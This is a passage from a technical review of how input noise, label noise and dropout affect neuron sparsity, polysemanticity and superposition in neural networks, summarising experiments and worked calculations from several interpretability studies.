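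In one exception, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a low learning rate or large batches on the 256-number inputs produced networks in which about half of the neurons stayed active. These networks reached the same training loss as the sparse ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that large batches remove the effect of the noise by averaging it out. But the theory's three terms are part of the average loss, so a larger batch should estimate them more accurately instead of removing them. It seems more likely that this task has both sparse and non-sparse good solutions, and that random variation in the updates helps training find the sparse ones. On raw pixels, every network became sparse whatever the batch size, and the sparse solutions had lower losses.

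Neurons could also die later in training. In one network of 1,000 neurons trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, about 92% of the neurons eventually died, long after the loss and sparsity had settled. Neither training nor validation loss got worse. The choice of when to stop training therefore matters for interpretability, because a person would find many selective neurons if it stopped earlier but relatively few living ones if it stopped later.

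### Edge and spot detectors

Each neuron in this network has one incoming weight for each colour value of each pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image. These images looked random without noise, but with noise many showed Gabor filters or centre-surround fields, two patterns familiar from neuroscience. Gabor filters are small striped patches that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Centre-surround fields respond to a spot that is lighter or darker than the area around it. The patterns began to appear at *σ* = 0.1 and were clearest between 0.3 and 1.5.

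Bricken and colleagues also trained L1 and top-k networks on the same pixels. Strong L1 penalties produced Gabor filters only when the researchers fixed the length of the weight vectors, and they produced no centre-surround fields. In the top-k networks, the most active neurons had large, nearly uniform weights with no visible pattern, and some others memorised individual training images. With all three methods (noise, L1 and top-k), sparser networks reconstructed images less accurately and had more dead neurons. The sparsity came largely from these dead neurons in the top-k networks, but not in the other two.

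An edge detector is easier to interpret than a random pattern of weights, so this is some evidence that noise helps, but it comes only from looking at pictures. Bricken and colleagues displayed the neurons that were most active on a few chosen images. They did not count how many of the 10,000 neurons had a recognisable pattern or ask people to identify the patterns. These neurons also read directly from pixels, so pictures of their weights cannot show whether noise would separate cats from cars in a later layer.

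The researchers also tried to measure specialisation, but the standard measures wrongly ranked the random-looking weights of the noise-free network as more specialised than the structured ones. This can happen because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. A more direct test, which showed trained networks the same images with many different samples of noise, supported the theory. The changes in different neurons' activations varied together less in networks that had been trained with more noise.

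### Other nonlinearities and deeper networks

The link between noise and sparsity held across several image datasets, for layers of 100 to 100,000 neurons, and for Gaussian, Laplace and salt-and-pepper noise. The choice of nonlinearity mattered more, as networks using GELU or ELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU, generally became sparser with noise but less so than ReLU networks. Since GELU and ELU rarely output exactly zero, the researchers counted a neuron as inactive if its activation was very close to zero. By this standard, the GELU networks had no inactive neurons on the 256-number inputs.

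The sigmoid and tanh functions are flat at both ends, so noise has little effect on a neuron whether it is fully on or fully off. The paper's main text reports that neither function produced sparsity. According to the appendix, however, sigmoid neurons did become sparser on raw pixels, though less than GELU or ReLU neurons and without forming the edge and spot detectors.

Bricken and colleagues also trained small language models with three transformer blocks, adding noise before each MLP layer for the first 200,000 of 1.7 million training steps. The table shows the share of neurons that were active at the end of training.

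| Noise *σ* | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 3.048 | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 3.002 | 44.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 3.011 | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 3.134 | 42.0% |

At *σ* = 3, the second layer had about an eighth as many active neurons as it did in the ordinary model. No neurons were dead, and predictions on new text were no worse. The sparsity also lasted through about 1.5 million steps in which the noise no longer encouraged it. However, the models were very small by current standards, and the noise was added at every MLP layer instead of only at the input, so the result doesn't show that noisy inputs alone would make a large language model sparse.

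The other deep networks did less well. In a three-layer MLP with noise only at the input, the second and third layers became sparse, but with Adam this was almost entirely because neurons had died. SGD left dead neurons only in the last layer. AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, classified about 82% of new images correctly without noise but only 54% to 65% after noisy training with Adam, even though the researchers had removed the noise well before the end. Its sparsity also came from dead neurons, and reviving them did not restore the accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers are incompatible with this kind of training, but they did not establish why.

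### Wrong labels also make neurons fire less

Noise can also enter through the labels. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) replaced each label with a random one with probability *p*, drawing again at every training step, so the network could not memorise the errors. They also tested label smoothing, a common technique that spreads a little of the target probability over all classes. With ten classes and *p* = 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class.

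| Task | Change to the labels | Active neurons before | Active neurons after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling points on a cube's surface from points just inside | Random with *p* = 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random with *p* = 0.1 | 25% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, second-to-last layer of a ResNet-20 | Smoothed with *p* = 0.1 | 46.9% | 27.5% |

On the 60-dimensional cube task, label noise also cut the error on new points from 49% to 21%. Cornacchia and colleagues chose this task because a network can solve it with few active neurons, so label noise probably helps more here than on most tasks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly above 92% with and without smoothing.

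With label noise, wrong labels repeatedly push the network away from confident answers. Unlike input noise, label noise doesn't pass through the neurons, so a negative bias has nothing to block. Suppose a single weight of 2 multiplies an input of 1, giving an output of 2, but the label is negative. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a simple loss, one training step lowers the weight to 1.9. Cornacchia and colleagues prove more generally that when a label contradicts the answer of a two-class network, a small enough training step reduces the overall size of the weights in every layer.

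Smaller weights alone would not make neurons sparse, just as rescaling does not under an L1 penalty. The biases have to fall relative to the weights. When the researchers made every label random, the weights shrank at first while the biases kept falling, until hardly any input could activate a neuron. In networks without biases, the weights themselves shrank almost to zero. The theory covers only fully random labels, where there is nothing to learn. With 10% or 20% random labels, the correct labels presumably preserve the useful responses while the random ones weaken the rest, but the evidence for that is experimental.

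Cornacchia and colleagues also counted how often each neuron in the digit network fired for each digit. With label noise, the neurons' activity was more concentrated on particular digits. This informal measure of class selectivity gives more information than a count of active neurons, but it doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning.

### Does noise make networks easier to interpret?

Two further studies looked at something closer to interpretability, although neither scored individual neurons. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained image classifiers whose neurons have no threshold. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. This makes it possible to rewrite the score for a class, such as the digit 5, as

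$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

where each *v*ᵢ is an eigenvector, a pattern that the network compares with the input *x*, and the eigenvalue *λ*ᵢ determines how much the match counts for or against the class. The patterns can be displayed as images. Without noise, the most important ones concentrated on a few outlying pixels, which is a sign of overfitting. As Pearce and colleagues added more Gaussian noise to the training images, the patterns looked more like digits, and fewer of them mattered to the score. Gaussian noise on every pixel worked best. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image, gave worse results.

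The researchers judged the patterns by eye. An eigenvector also combines the weights of many neurons, so a clear pattern doesn't mean that any one neuron is clear. Still, the result suggests that noise can help for reasons unrelated to sparsity. These neurons have no threshold, so a negative bias can't filter out the noise. A more likely explanation is that each pixel has its own noise, so spreading the weight over a whole stroke is safer than relying heavily on a few pixels.

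Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, turned the effect of input noise into an explicit penalty. They add random changes of a fixed size *ε* to each image and measure *D*ᵢⱼ, the average absolute change in the activation of neuron *j* in layer *i*. Their formula first divides by the neuron's average activation and later multiplies by it again, so the penalty simplifies to

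$$\lambda\sum_i \frac{1}{\varepsilon\,n_i}\sum_j D_{ij}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of neurons in the layer. Noisy training penalises a change in a neuron only if it affects the output, whereas this penalises the change in the neuron itself. It should also favour inactive ReLU neurons, which hardly respond to small changes in the input, but Moshe and colleagues did not report how many neurons were active. Because the average activation cancels out, a plain ReLU network could also evade the penalty by rescaling, as with L1.

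They did measure the quality of saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. One test checks whether removing the pixels that a map ranks as important changes the prediction as much as it should. In a small residual network, the score on this test rose from −0.22 to 0.46 with the penalty. It reached 0.15 with a Jacobian penalty and 0.42 with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. Accuracy fell from 97% to 90% with either penalty and to 79% with adversarial training. In a second network, VGG19, the penalty raised the score only from −0.18 to −0.08. Better maps make individual predictions easier to explain, but a map can highlight the cat in a photograph even if the neurons that contributed to the prediction also respond to cars.

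Only Klindt and colleagues compared robustness to noise with an interpretability score for individual units. Their score is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most strongly, and it was correlated with robustness. This fits the idea that noisy training would favour interpretable neurons, but they did not test it by training networks with noise. The correlation could have a simpler cause, especially in the early layer they studied. A neuron that responds to a large patch of blue is robust because the noise averages out over many pixels, and its top images look alike because they are all blue. Training with noise might produce more such neurons without separating the meanings of any neuron that has several.

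## What does noise inside the network do to neurons?

Noise added inside the network is usually independent from one neuron to the next, so averaging two copies of a neuron halves the variance of the noise. Training with internal noise therefore encourages duplicate neurons. Input noise does not have this effect, because two neurons with the same weights receive the same noise, and averaging them does not reduce it. It is less clear that internal noise encourages neurons with a single meaning, and dropout can discourage them.

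### How much information can a noisy neuron carry?

Without noise, one activation could in principle store any number of features. An activation of 0.74 could represent a strength of 0.7 for one feature and 0.4 for another, and further digits could hold further features. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would make the second digit unreadable. Shannon's formula gives the general limit for Gaussian noise:

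$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

Here *P* is the signal power (the variance of the activation across inputs), *N* is the variance of the noise, and *C* is the capacity in bits. If *P* is 15 and *N* is 1, the capacity is 2 bits, enough to distinguish about four levels.

This limit matters only if something keeps the activations small. If the activations were ten times larger, *P* would rise to 1,500 and the capacity to 5.3 bits. A bounded activation function such as tanh prevents this, and normalisation or a penalty on large activations can have a similar effect.

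When neurons are noisy, separating overlapping features amplifies the noise. Suppose two neurons carry two features whose directions are at an angle *θ*, and each neuron has noise with variance *σ*². A linear readout that fully separates the features has noise variance *σ*²/sin²*θ* in its estimate of each feature.

| Angle between the features | Noise variance after separation |
|---|---|
| 90 degrees | *σ*² |
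| 45 degrees | 2*σ*² |
| 30 degrees | 4*σ*² |
| 10 degrees | 33*σ*² |

The network can avoid amplifying the noise by not separating the features fully, but then each feature produces a false signal for the other. This matters less if the features are rare and a ReLU can remove the false signals.

A limit on information doesn't require one feature per neuron either. Encoding whether a feature is present takes only about 0.08 bits if it is present on 1% of inputs, so a neuron with a capacity of 2 bits could in principle encode about 25 such features. That would require a very efficient code, which may be hard to read. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculated that an ideal code needs about 0.1 neurons per feature when each feature is absent 90% of the time and carries a lot of information when present. This fitted Elhage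 and colleagues' toy networks fairly well. Marshall and Kirchner also showed that, for some tasks, almost no optimal code has a fast decoding method, and they expect networks with nearly optimal codes to be very difficult to interpret.

Noise left on after training could also help an auditor, because signals that are well below the noise across the whole layer would have little effect on the output. The auditor could not safely ignore a signal just because it is weak in every neuron, since it can still be strong across the layer. For example, if 100 neurons each carry the same signal at a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, averaging them leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by ten, which makes the signal twice as large as the noise.

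### Does Gaussian noise line features up with neurons?

Equal Gaussian noise on every neuron of a linear layer can't favour the neuron axes. Let *h* be the layer's activations and *ε* the noise. If we rotate the layer with a matrix *Q* and undo the rotation in the next layer, the result is

$$Q^{T}(Qh+\varepsilon) = h + Q^{T}\varepsilon$$

Rotating the noise leaves its covariance unchanged, since *Q*ᵀ(*σ*²*I*)*Q* = *σ*²*I*. The next layer receives the same signal with the same distribution of noise, so the expected loss is the same for every rotation. Noise can reduce the overlap between features in such a layer, but the neurons may still respond to mixtures of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by the number of meanings per neuron.

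The effect on the weights points to the same conclusion. If the next layer computes an output by multiplying each activation by a weight *w*ⱼ and adding up the results, noise changes the average squared error from *r*² to

$$r^2 + \sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$$

This is an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights, and rotation doesn't change a sum of squares. The penalty does reward copying neurons, because replacing one weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5.

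A nonlinearity can make it matter how features are distributed across neurons, depending on where the noise enters. If the noise enters before a ReLU and inactive neurons are far below their thresholds, only the active neurons pass it on. The total noise variance is then *σ*² for a feature carried by one neuron and 2*σ*² for a feature that activates two neurons at 0.71 each, so the loss can favour using only one. If the noise enters after the ReLU, it affects active and inactive neurons alike, and the total variance across the two neurons is 2*σ*² in both cases.

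Limiting each neuron's activation can even favour mixing features. Suppose each activation must stay between −1 and 1, and only one of two features is present at a time. With one feature per neuron, the strongest possible signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both neurons respond to both features, the signals can be (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are still at right angles but have twice the power. If *P*/*N* was 3, it becomes 6, and the capacity for each feature rises from 1 bit to 1.4. A ReLU neuron could not use this layout because it can't produce −1. Lecomte and colleagues, in related work cited in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found that noise produced polysemantic neurons even without a shortage of neurons.

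Trained networks show some preference for particular axes even without added Gaussian noise. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image classifier AlexNet and counted how many different labelled concepts matched at least one neuron. A random rotation reduced this number by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The original neurons were therefore much easier to interpret than arbitrary directions in the same layer.

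*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) offers more direct evidence that the nonlinearity sets these axes. In one experiment, a small digit classifier applied tanh along 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 neurons, instead of to each neuron. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions, not the neuron axes.

Studies that compare separately trained networks have more mixed results. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that image classifiers trained from different random starts match each other better neuron by neuron than they do after the neuron axes are rotated. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found large differences between the neurons of separately trained networks, but also that an arbitrary rotation was not an adequate substitute for the neuron axes. The directions of the neurons can therefore matter even if training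 doesn't produce the same neurons each time.

### Why dropout rewards copies

Dropout treats neurons differently from other directions because it switches off whole neurons. At a rate of 0.5, it sets each activation to zero half the time and usually doubles the ones it keeps, so that the average stays the same. An activation of 1 therefore becomes either 0 or 2, and the squared error is 1 in both cases.

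Suppose there are two neurons, and feature 1 is present with strength 1 while feature 2 is absent. The correct output is (1, 0). The table compares three layouts: one feature per neuron, two copies of feature 1 that the next layer averages, and both features rotated by 45 degrees.

| Neurons kept | One feature per neuron | Two copies of feature 1 | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 0), error 1 | (2, 0), error 1 | (2, 0), error 1 |
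| Only the first | (2, 0), error 1 | (1, 0), error 0 | (1, −1), error 1 |
| Only the second | (0, 0), error 1 | (1, 0), error 0 | (1, 1), error 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0), error 1 | (0, 0), error 1 | (0, 0), error 1 |
| **Average error** | **1** | **0.5** | **1** |

Copying halves the total error, while rotation leaves it unchanged. The rotated layout reduces feature 1's average error to 0.5 but adds an error of 0.5 to feature 2. The total stays at 1 for any angle because the noise is proportional to each activation and rotation doesn't change the sum of squared activations.

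A ReLU on the output would favour the rotated layout, because it would turn the incorrect −1 into 0 and reduce the average error to 0.75, while the aligned layout's error would stay at 1. Dropout doesn't favour alignment in this example, though it could do so indirectly in a network where a nonlinearity causes mixed neurons to increase the error.

The next layer can also reduce the error by using smaller weights, since an output of 1 or 0 is closer to the correct answer on average than an output of 2 or 0. With the best weights, the average errors become 0.5 for one feature per neuron, 0.33 for two copies and 0.5 for the rotated layout. Copying still does best on feature 1, but it leaves no neuron for feature 2. If the two features never appear together, using both neurons for feature 1 gives a lower total error once feature 1 is more than three times as common as feature 2. This is because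 the second copy reduces the error by 0.17 each time feature 1 appears, but having no neuron for feature 2 increases the error by 0.5 each time feature 2 appears.

Exact copies are as easy to interpret as the original neuron, since two neurons that respond only to cats are both monosemantic. But mixing features can give the same protection against losing a neuron while using fewer neurons. Suppose one neuron represents cat, another represents car, and a third represents their sum. If the cat neuron drops out while the car neuron's activation is 0.6 and the sum neuron's is 1.4, the network can recover a cat strength of 0.8 by subtraction. Protecting both features with copies would take four neurons instead of three. However, the sum neuron in the three-neuron layout is polysemantic, and the next layer has to work out which neuron is missing.

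Marshall and Kirchner describe dropout as a channel that erases part of a message. Without redundancy, each dropout layer removes a share *D* of the remaining information, leaving *C*(1 − *D*)ᴺ of an original capacity *C* after *N* layers. With error correction, the network can preserve *C*(1 − *D*) through all of them. At a dropout rate of one half, four layers would leave 6% of the capacity without redundancy and 50% with error correction. Dropout therefore puts strong pressure on deep networks to become redundant, but the formula doesn't specify whether they do so with copies or mixtures.

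### What happened when researchers used dropout

The location of dropout made a large difference in two experiments on AlexNet. Bau and colleagues compared the ordinary network, which had dropout in its fully connected layers, with a version that had no dropout. They measured neurons in the last convolutional layer, which comes before the fully connected layers. Without dropout, more neurons detected textures and fewer detected objects. Classification accuracy was 49.2% without dropout and 50.0% with it.

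This is evidence that dropout changed what neurons in an earlier layer learned, but not that it gave each neuron a single meaning. A neuron counted as a detector if its most active regions overlapped with a labelled concept by more than 0.04, so it could have several other meanings. The experiment is also from 2017 and used a design that is now very old.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, dropping 50% of that layer's neurons at a time during training. They otherwise kept the ordinary network's design. Far fewer neurons matched a labelled concept than in the ordinary network, and classification accuracy fell by 2%.

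They also removed neurons one at a time from trained networks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any single class. In an ordinary AlexNet, for example, removing a neuron that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. When they trained the layer with dropout, removing a single neuron lowered accuracy on any one class much less, because the network had spread the information about each class over more neurons.

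Dropout seems to have spread concepts across neurons that individually matched them less well. Exact copying would explain the smaller damage but not the loss of interpretable neurons, since a copy of a bed detector would still match beds. Neurons in the layer before became more important to particular classes. This finding and Bau and colleagues' result both suggest that dropout can make neurons in the layer before it more specialised. Dropout on a layer can therefore make that layer harder to interpret even if it helps an earlier one.

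Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, asked how dropout affects the number of features a layer represents. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and calculated the share *p*ᵢ of the total activation that came from each feature. They then counted the effective features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, *F* is 2.6. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

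Bereska and colleagues trained networks on three small tasks about whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. The networks had between 16 and 128 hidden neurons, and dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.9. More dropout consistently reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50%, and the effect was greater in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues think that redundant encoding takes up capacity, so the network loses its less essential features. This is the same trade-off as using two neurons for a common feature and none for a rare one.

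The result suggests that dropout can reduce superposition without making neurons monosemantic. The layer may represent few enough features that they don't overlap, yet each feature could still be spread over several neurons. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the networks had learned less. Bereska and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary and exploratory, and their autoencoders do not test what individual neurons mean.

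Marshall and Kirchner's experiments have a similar limitation. They trained image autoencoders with different amounts of dropout and measured how much the activations varied along each of a layer's main directions. With more dropout, fewer directions accounted for most of the variation, as expected from a more redundant code. But this measurement gives the same result after any rotation of the layer's activations, so it can't distinguish a layer with many copies of interpretable neurons from one in which every neuron mixes several features.

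### Why internal noise might have no visible effect

Pearce and colleagues tried both kinds of internal noise on the digit classifiers that had learned clearer patterns when trained on noisy images. Gaussian noise on the activations had no measurable effect in any of their experiments. Dropout didn't seem to matter either, and the networks still overfitted to a few pixels even at dropout rates above one half. Noise in the images had the largest effect of the methods they tried.

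The researchers suggest that their models may have been too shallow for activation noise to matter, and that dropout might have more effect in larger models or models with less spare capacity. Another possible reason for the first result is that activation noise in a network with one hidden layer acts much like an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. These models already had strong weight decay, so adding a similar penalty might change little.

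Their method could also miss changes in individual neurons, because each pattern combines the weights of many neurons. For example, if dropout made the network replace one neuron with two identical copies, each with half the original's outgoing weights, the combined pattern would stay the same. So the null results are good evidence that internal noise did not fix overfitting in these classifiers, but weak evidence about whether it changed the neurons.

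### Using noise to separate one chosen feature

A student project called SONI (selective orthogonalisation via noise injection) fine-tunes a network with noise along the direction of one chosen feature, rather than adding equal noise to every neuron. This is meant to move every other feature to a right angle from the chosen one, while still letting the other features overlap with each other. Someone could then monitor or remove the chosen feature with less effect on the others.

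If *h* is the layer's activation vector and *t* is the target direction, with a length of 1, the method replaces *h* with

$$h' = h + \sigma\,f(\cos(h,t))\,z\,t$$

where *z* is a random number and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. The function *f* is zero when *h* is at a right angle to the target or exactly aligned with it. In between, it rises as *h* gets closer to the target's direction, before falling back to zero at exact alignment. It also rises towards the opposite direction, where it reaches its maximum. An input that activates only the target feature therefore has no noise, while an input that activates an overlapping feature does. Rotating the overlapping feature away from the target reduces its noise, but making it longer or shorter does not change *f*.

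The students first trained Elhage and colleagues' toy network to store five features in two dimensions, where they formed a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, two features are 72 degrees from the target and two are 144 degrees from it, so their noise would be roughly 0.3 and 0.8 of the maximum. After fine-tuning, the target was at a right angle to every remaining feature, but two of the five features had disappeared, including one that was more important to the task than the target. The other two surviving features had to share the only remaining axis.

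The method also worked in toy networks with 20, 400 and 1,600 features, with only a small increase in error. Directions in larger spaces are already closer to right angles to each other, so less had to change. Stronger noise consistently increased the error and shortened the target's vector, and beyond a certain strength it stopped improving the separation.

SONI failed when more than about one feature was active per input on average. The noise depends on the direction of the whole activation vector, which no longer matches any single feature when several are active. Even at an average of one active feature per input, when a given feature is active, at least one other is also active about 63% of the time, assuming that features occur independently. This is a serious obstacle for language models, because a single sentence can involve grammar, places and several people at once. The students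 have not tested SONI on a language model or shown that it improves monitoring or editing.

Even when SONI works, it separates feature directions without aligning them with neurons. The neurons can therefore remain polysemantic, as *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out. SONI also needs the target feature's direction in advance, so it can make a known feature easier to isolate but can't help an auditor find an unknown one.

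## Why can a sparse neuron still have several meanings?

Superposition is the usual explanation for sparse neurons that still have several meanings, but there are others. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it, although many researchers equate the two. A sparsity penalty could therefore remove all the superposition in a layer and still leave neurons with several meanings. This can happen because two features end up on the same neuron by chance, because using a neuron in several contexts lowers the loss, or because training reaches a polysemantic solution even though an equally good monosemantic one exists.

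### Two features can settle on the same neuron by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the random weights at the start of training. A preliminary report on the same project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the process in a toy network with *n* features and *m* ≥ *n* neurons.

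Each input contains exactly one feature, with strength 1, and the network has to reproduce it. Feature *i* has a list of weights *W*ᵢ, one for each neuron, and the network uses the same weights to read the feature back. The hidden neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative, but there is a ReLU on the output. With an L1 penalty on the activations, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i\left[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\right]$$

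The first term is the error on the feature that is present, and it is zero when *W*ᵢ has length 1. The second is the false signal for absent features, and the third is the penalty.

At the start, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. If we ignore the false signals and a constant factor, a positive weight *w* then changes at the rate

$$(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,w - \lambda$$

Each weight grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above *λ*/(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and weights below it shrink. Suppose *λ* is 0.01 and the squared length of *W*ᵢ is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the small weights disappear, the squared length moves closer to 1 and the threshold rises, reaching 0.5 when the squared length is 0.98. Eventually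 only one weight is left.

The number of remaining weights falls roughly as 1/(*λt*)², where *λ* is the penalty strength and *t* is the training time, so a weaker penalty takes longer to reach the same result. The neuron that ends up with a feature is usually the one that had the largest weight for it at the start. The same neuron can easily have the largest starting weight for two features.

Whether two features can keep sharing a neuron depends on the signs of their weights. If dogs and aeroplanes both have positive weights on a neuron, each produces a false signal for the other. Training then tends to shrink both weights, and the neuron usually stops representing at least one of the features. If dogs have a positive weight and aeroplanes a negative one, the output ReLU removes the false signal, as in Elhage and colleagues' two-feature example, and the features can share the neuron without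 adding error.

### How many collisions should we expect?

Any two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with the same best neuron, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features and about 5 collisions. This is the same effect as in the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people has an even chance of a shared birthday despite 365 possible days. About half of the colliding pairs have opposite signs, so we should expect two or three polysemantic neurons.

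The experiments used 256 features (*n*) and between 256 and 4,096 neurons (*m*). The number of polysemantic neurons roughly followed the predicted *n*²/4*m*, which is 64 for the smallest network and 4 for the largest.

Avoiding every collision by adding neurons requires far more neurons than features. Keeping the expected number of colliding pairs below one takes about 5,000 neurons for 100 features and about 500 billion for a million. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of sparse autoencoders, similarly assumes at least *n*² neurons for *n* features, so that each feature very probably starts with a neuron focused on it alone.

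However, many uses of interpretability can tolerate a few shared neurons. With ten neurons per feature, just under 10% of features start with the same best neuron as another feature. The number of these collisions grows with the network, but the share of features affected depends only on the ratio of neurons to features.

### Which kinds of noise have the same effect?

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. As with an L1 penalty, this happens only if the noise favors representing a feature with one neuron over spreading it across many. Equal Gaussian noise on every neuron of a linear layer can't have this effect.

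A calculation for the toy network shows which noise can. For an absent feature, the output ReLU would receive −0.5 without noise, so it blocks any noise that doesn't exceed 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The shape of its distribution matters if one neuron carries the feature, but if many do, their separate noises add up to something close to a Gaussian regardless of their individual shapes. The table gives the average squared false signal.

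| Noise on each neuron | One neuron carries the feature | Many neurons share it |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Usually 0, but +3.16 or −3.16 on 10% of inputs | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Noise favours putting a feature in a single neuron when its kurtosis is roughly below 3, the value for a Gaussian. Noise that is always +1 or −1 does this because it never goes far above the threshold, while noise with rare extreme values favours spreading the feature across neurons. The outputs for absent features must also be below zero, because the advantage reverses above zero. Training encourages this by reducing positive overlaps between features.

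Noise can even make a collision useful in this network. The network has no biases, so when a feature with its own neuron is absent, the ReLU lets through half of the noise in that feature's output. If the absent feature instead shares a neuron with the feature that is present, and their weights have opposite signs, its output before the ReLU is around −1 and the ReLU blocks the noise completely.

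### Would these collisions survive in a real network?

Sharing a neuron by sign would fail when two features occur at once, but the toy network's inputs never contain more than one feature. In the discussion that followed *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, and perhaps vanish, if features could occur together. The reply was that the result is sensitive to this assumption, but that the assumption is fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

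Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to separate two rare features. Moving a feature from one neuron to another is also hard, because a small weight on the new neuron immediately adds to the L1 penalty but hardly improves the output.

Features that often occur together, like fur and whiskers in the earlier example, can merge for a different reason. Mencattini and colleagues argue that merging in sparse autoencoders depends on how often two features occur together rather than on whether they are correlated. Two independent features, each present on half of the inputs, are uncorrelated but occur together on a quarter of inputs, which can be enough for a tight limit on activity to favour merging them. More co-occurrence could therefore make unrelated features less likely to share a neuron by accident, but make common features more likely to merge.

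Two features can also share a neuron by using opposite signs, if the neuron's output can be negative. This is possible in the gated neurons of many recent language models but not in ordinary ReLU neurons. Much of the resulting polysemanticity wouldn't show up in Cammarata's audit, because it counts each sign separately.

Sharing by sign can still cause problems for someone monitoring the neuron. Shi and colleagues discuss two rare features stored in one dimension. A ReLU readout can recover both almost perfectly, but any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A monitor for dogs should therefore look only at positive activations instead of fitting a straight line to all of them.

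*Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes a repair but does not test it. One would copy the shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training. With an L1 penalty, each feature should then settle on one copy. If the noise determines which one, about half of the attempts would separate the features, and one could repeat the procedure on the rest.

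### Why cross-entropy can favour several meanings

Chance collisions can give a neuron several meanings even when neurons are plentiful, and when neurons are scarce, giving one several meanings can also reduce the loss. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0 nats for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 1/2, and 6.91 nats for 1/1,000.

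Bricken and colleagues argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this loss can favour polysemantic neurons even when superposition is impossible because only one neuron is active at a time. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Two contexts are equally common, and a different token always follows each. When the neuron is off, the model gives every token the same probability.

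If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts that context perfectly but has a loss of 6.91 in the second, for an average of 3.45. If the neuron is on in both contexts, and so has two meanings, the model gives each of the two tokens a probability of 1/2, so the loss is only 0.69 in each.

With squared error, the two neurons would be equally good. Let the target be (1, 0) in the first context and (0, 1) in the second, and the output be (0, 0) when the neuron is off. A neuron for the first context has an error of 0 there and 1 in the second, which averages 0.5. A neuron for both contexts outputs (0.5, 0.5), so its error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in each. Cross-entropy differs because it rises without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero, so ignoring a context increases the loss much more than making a vague prediction for it.

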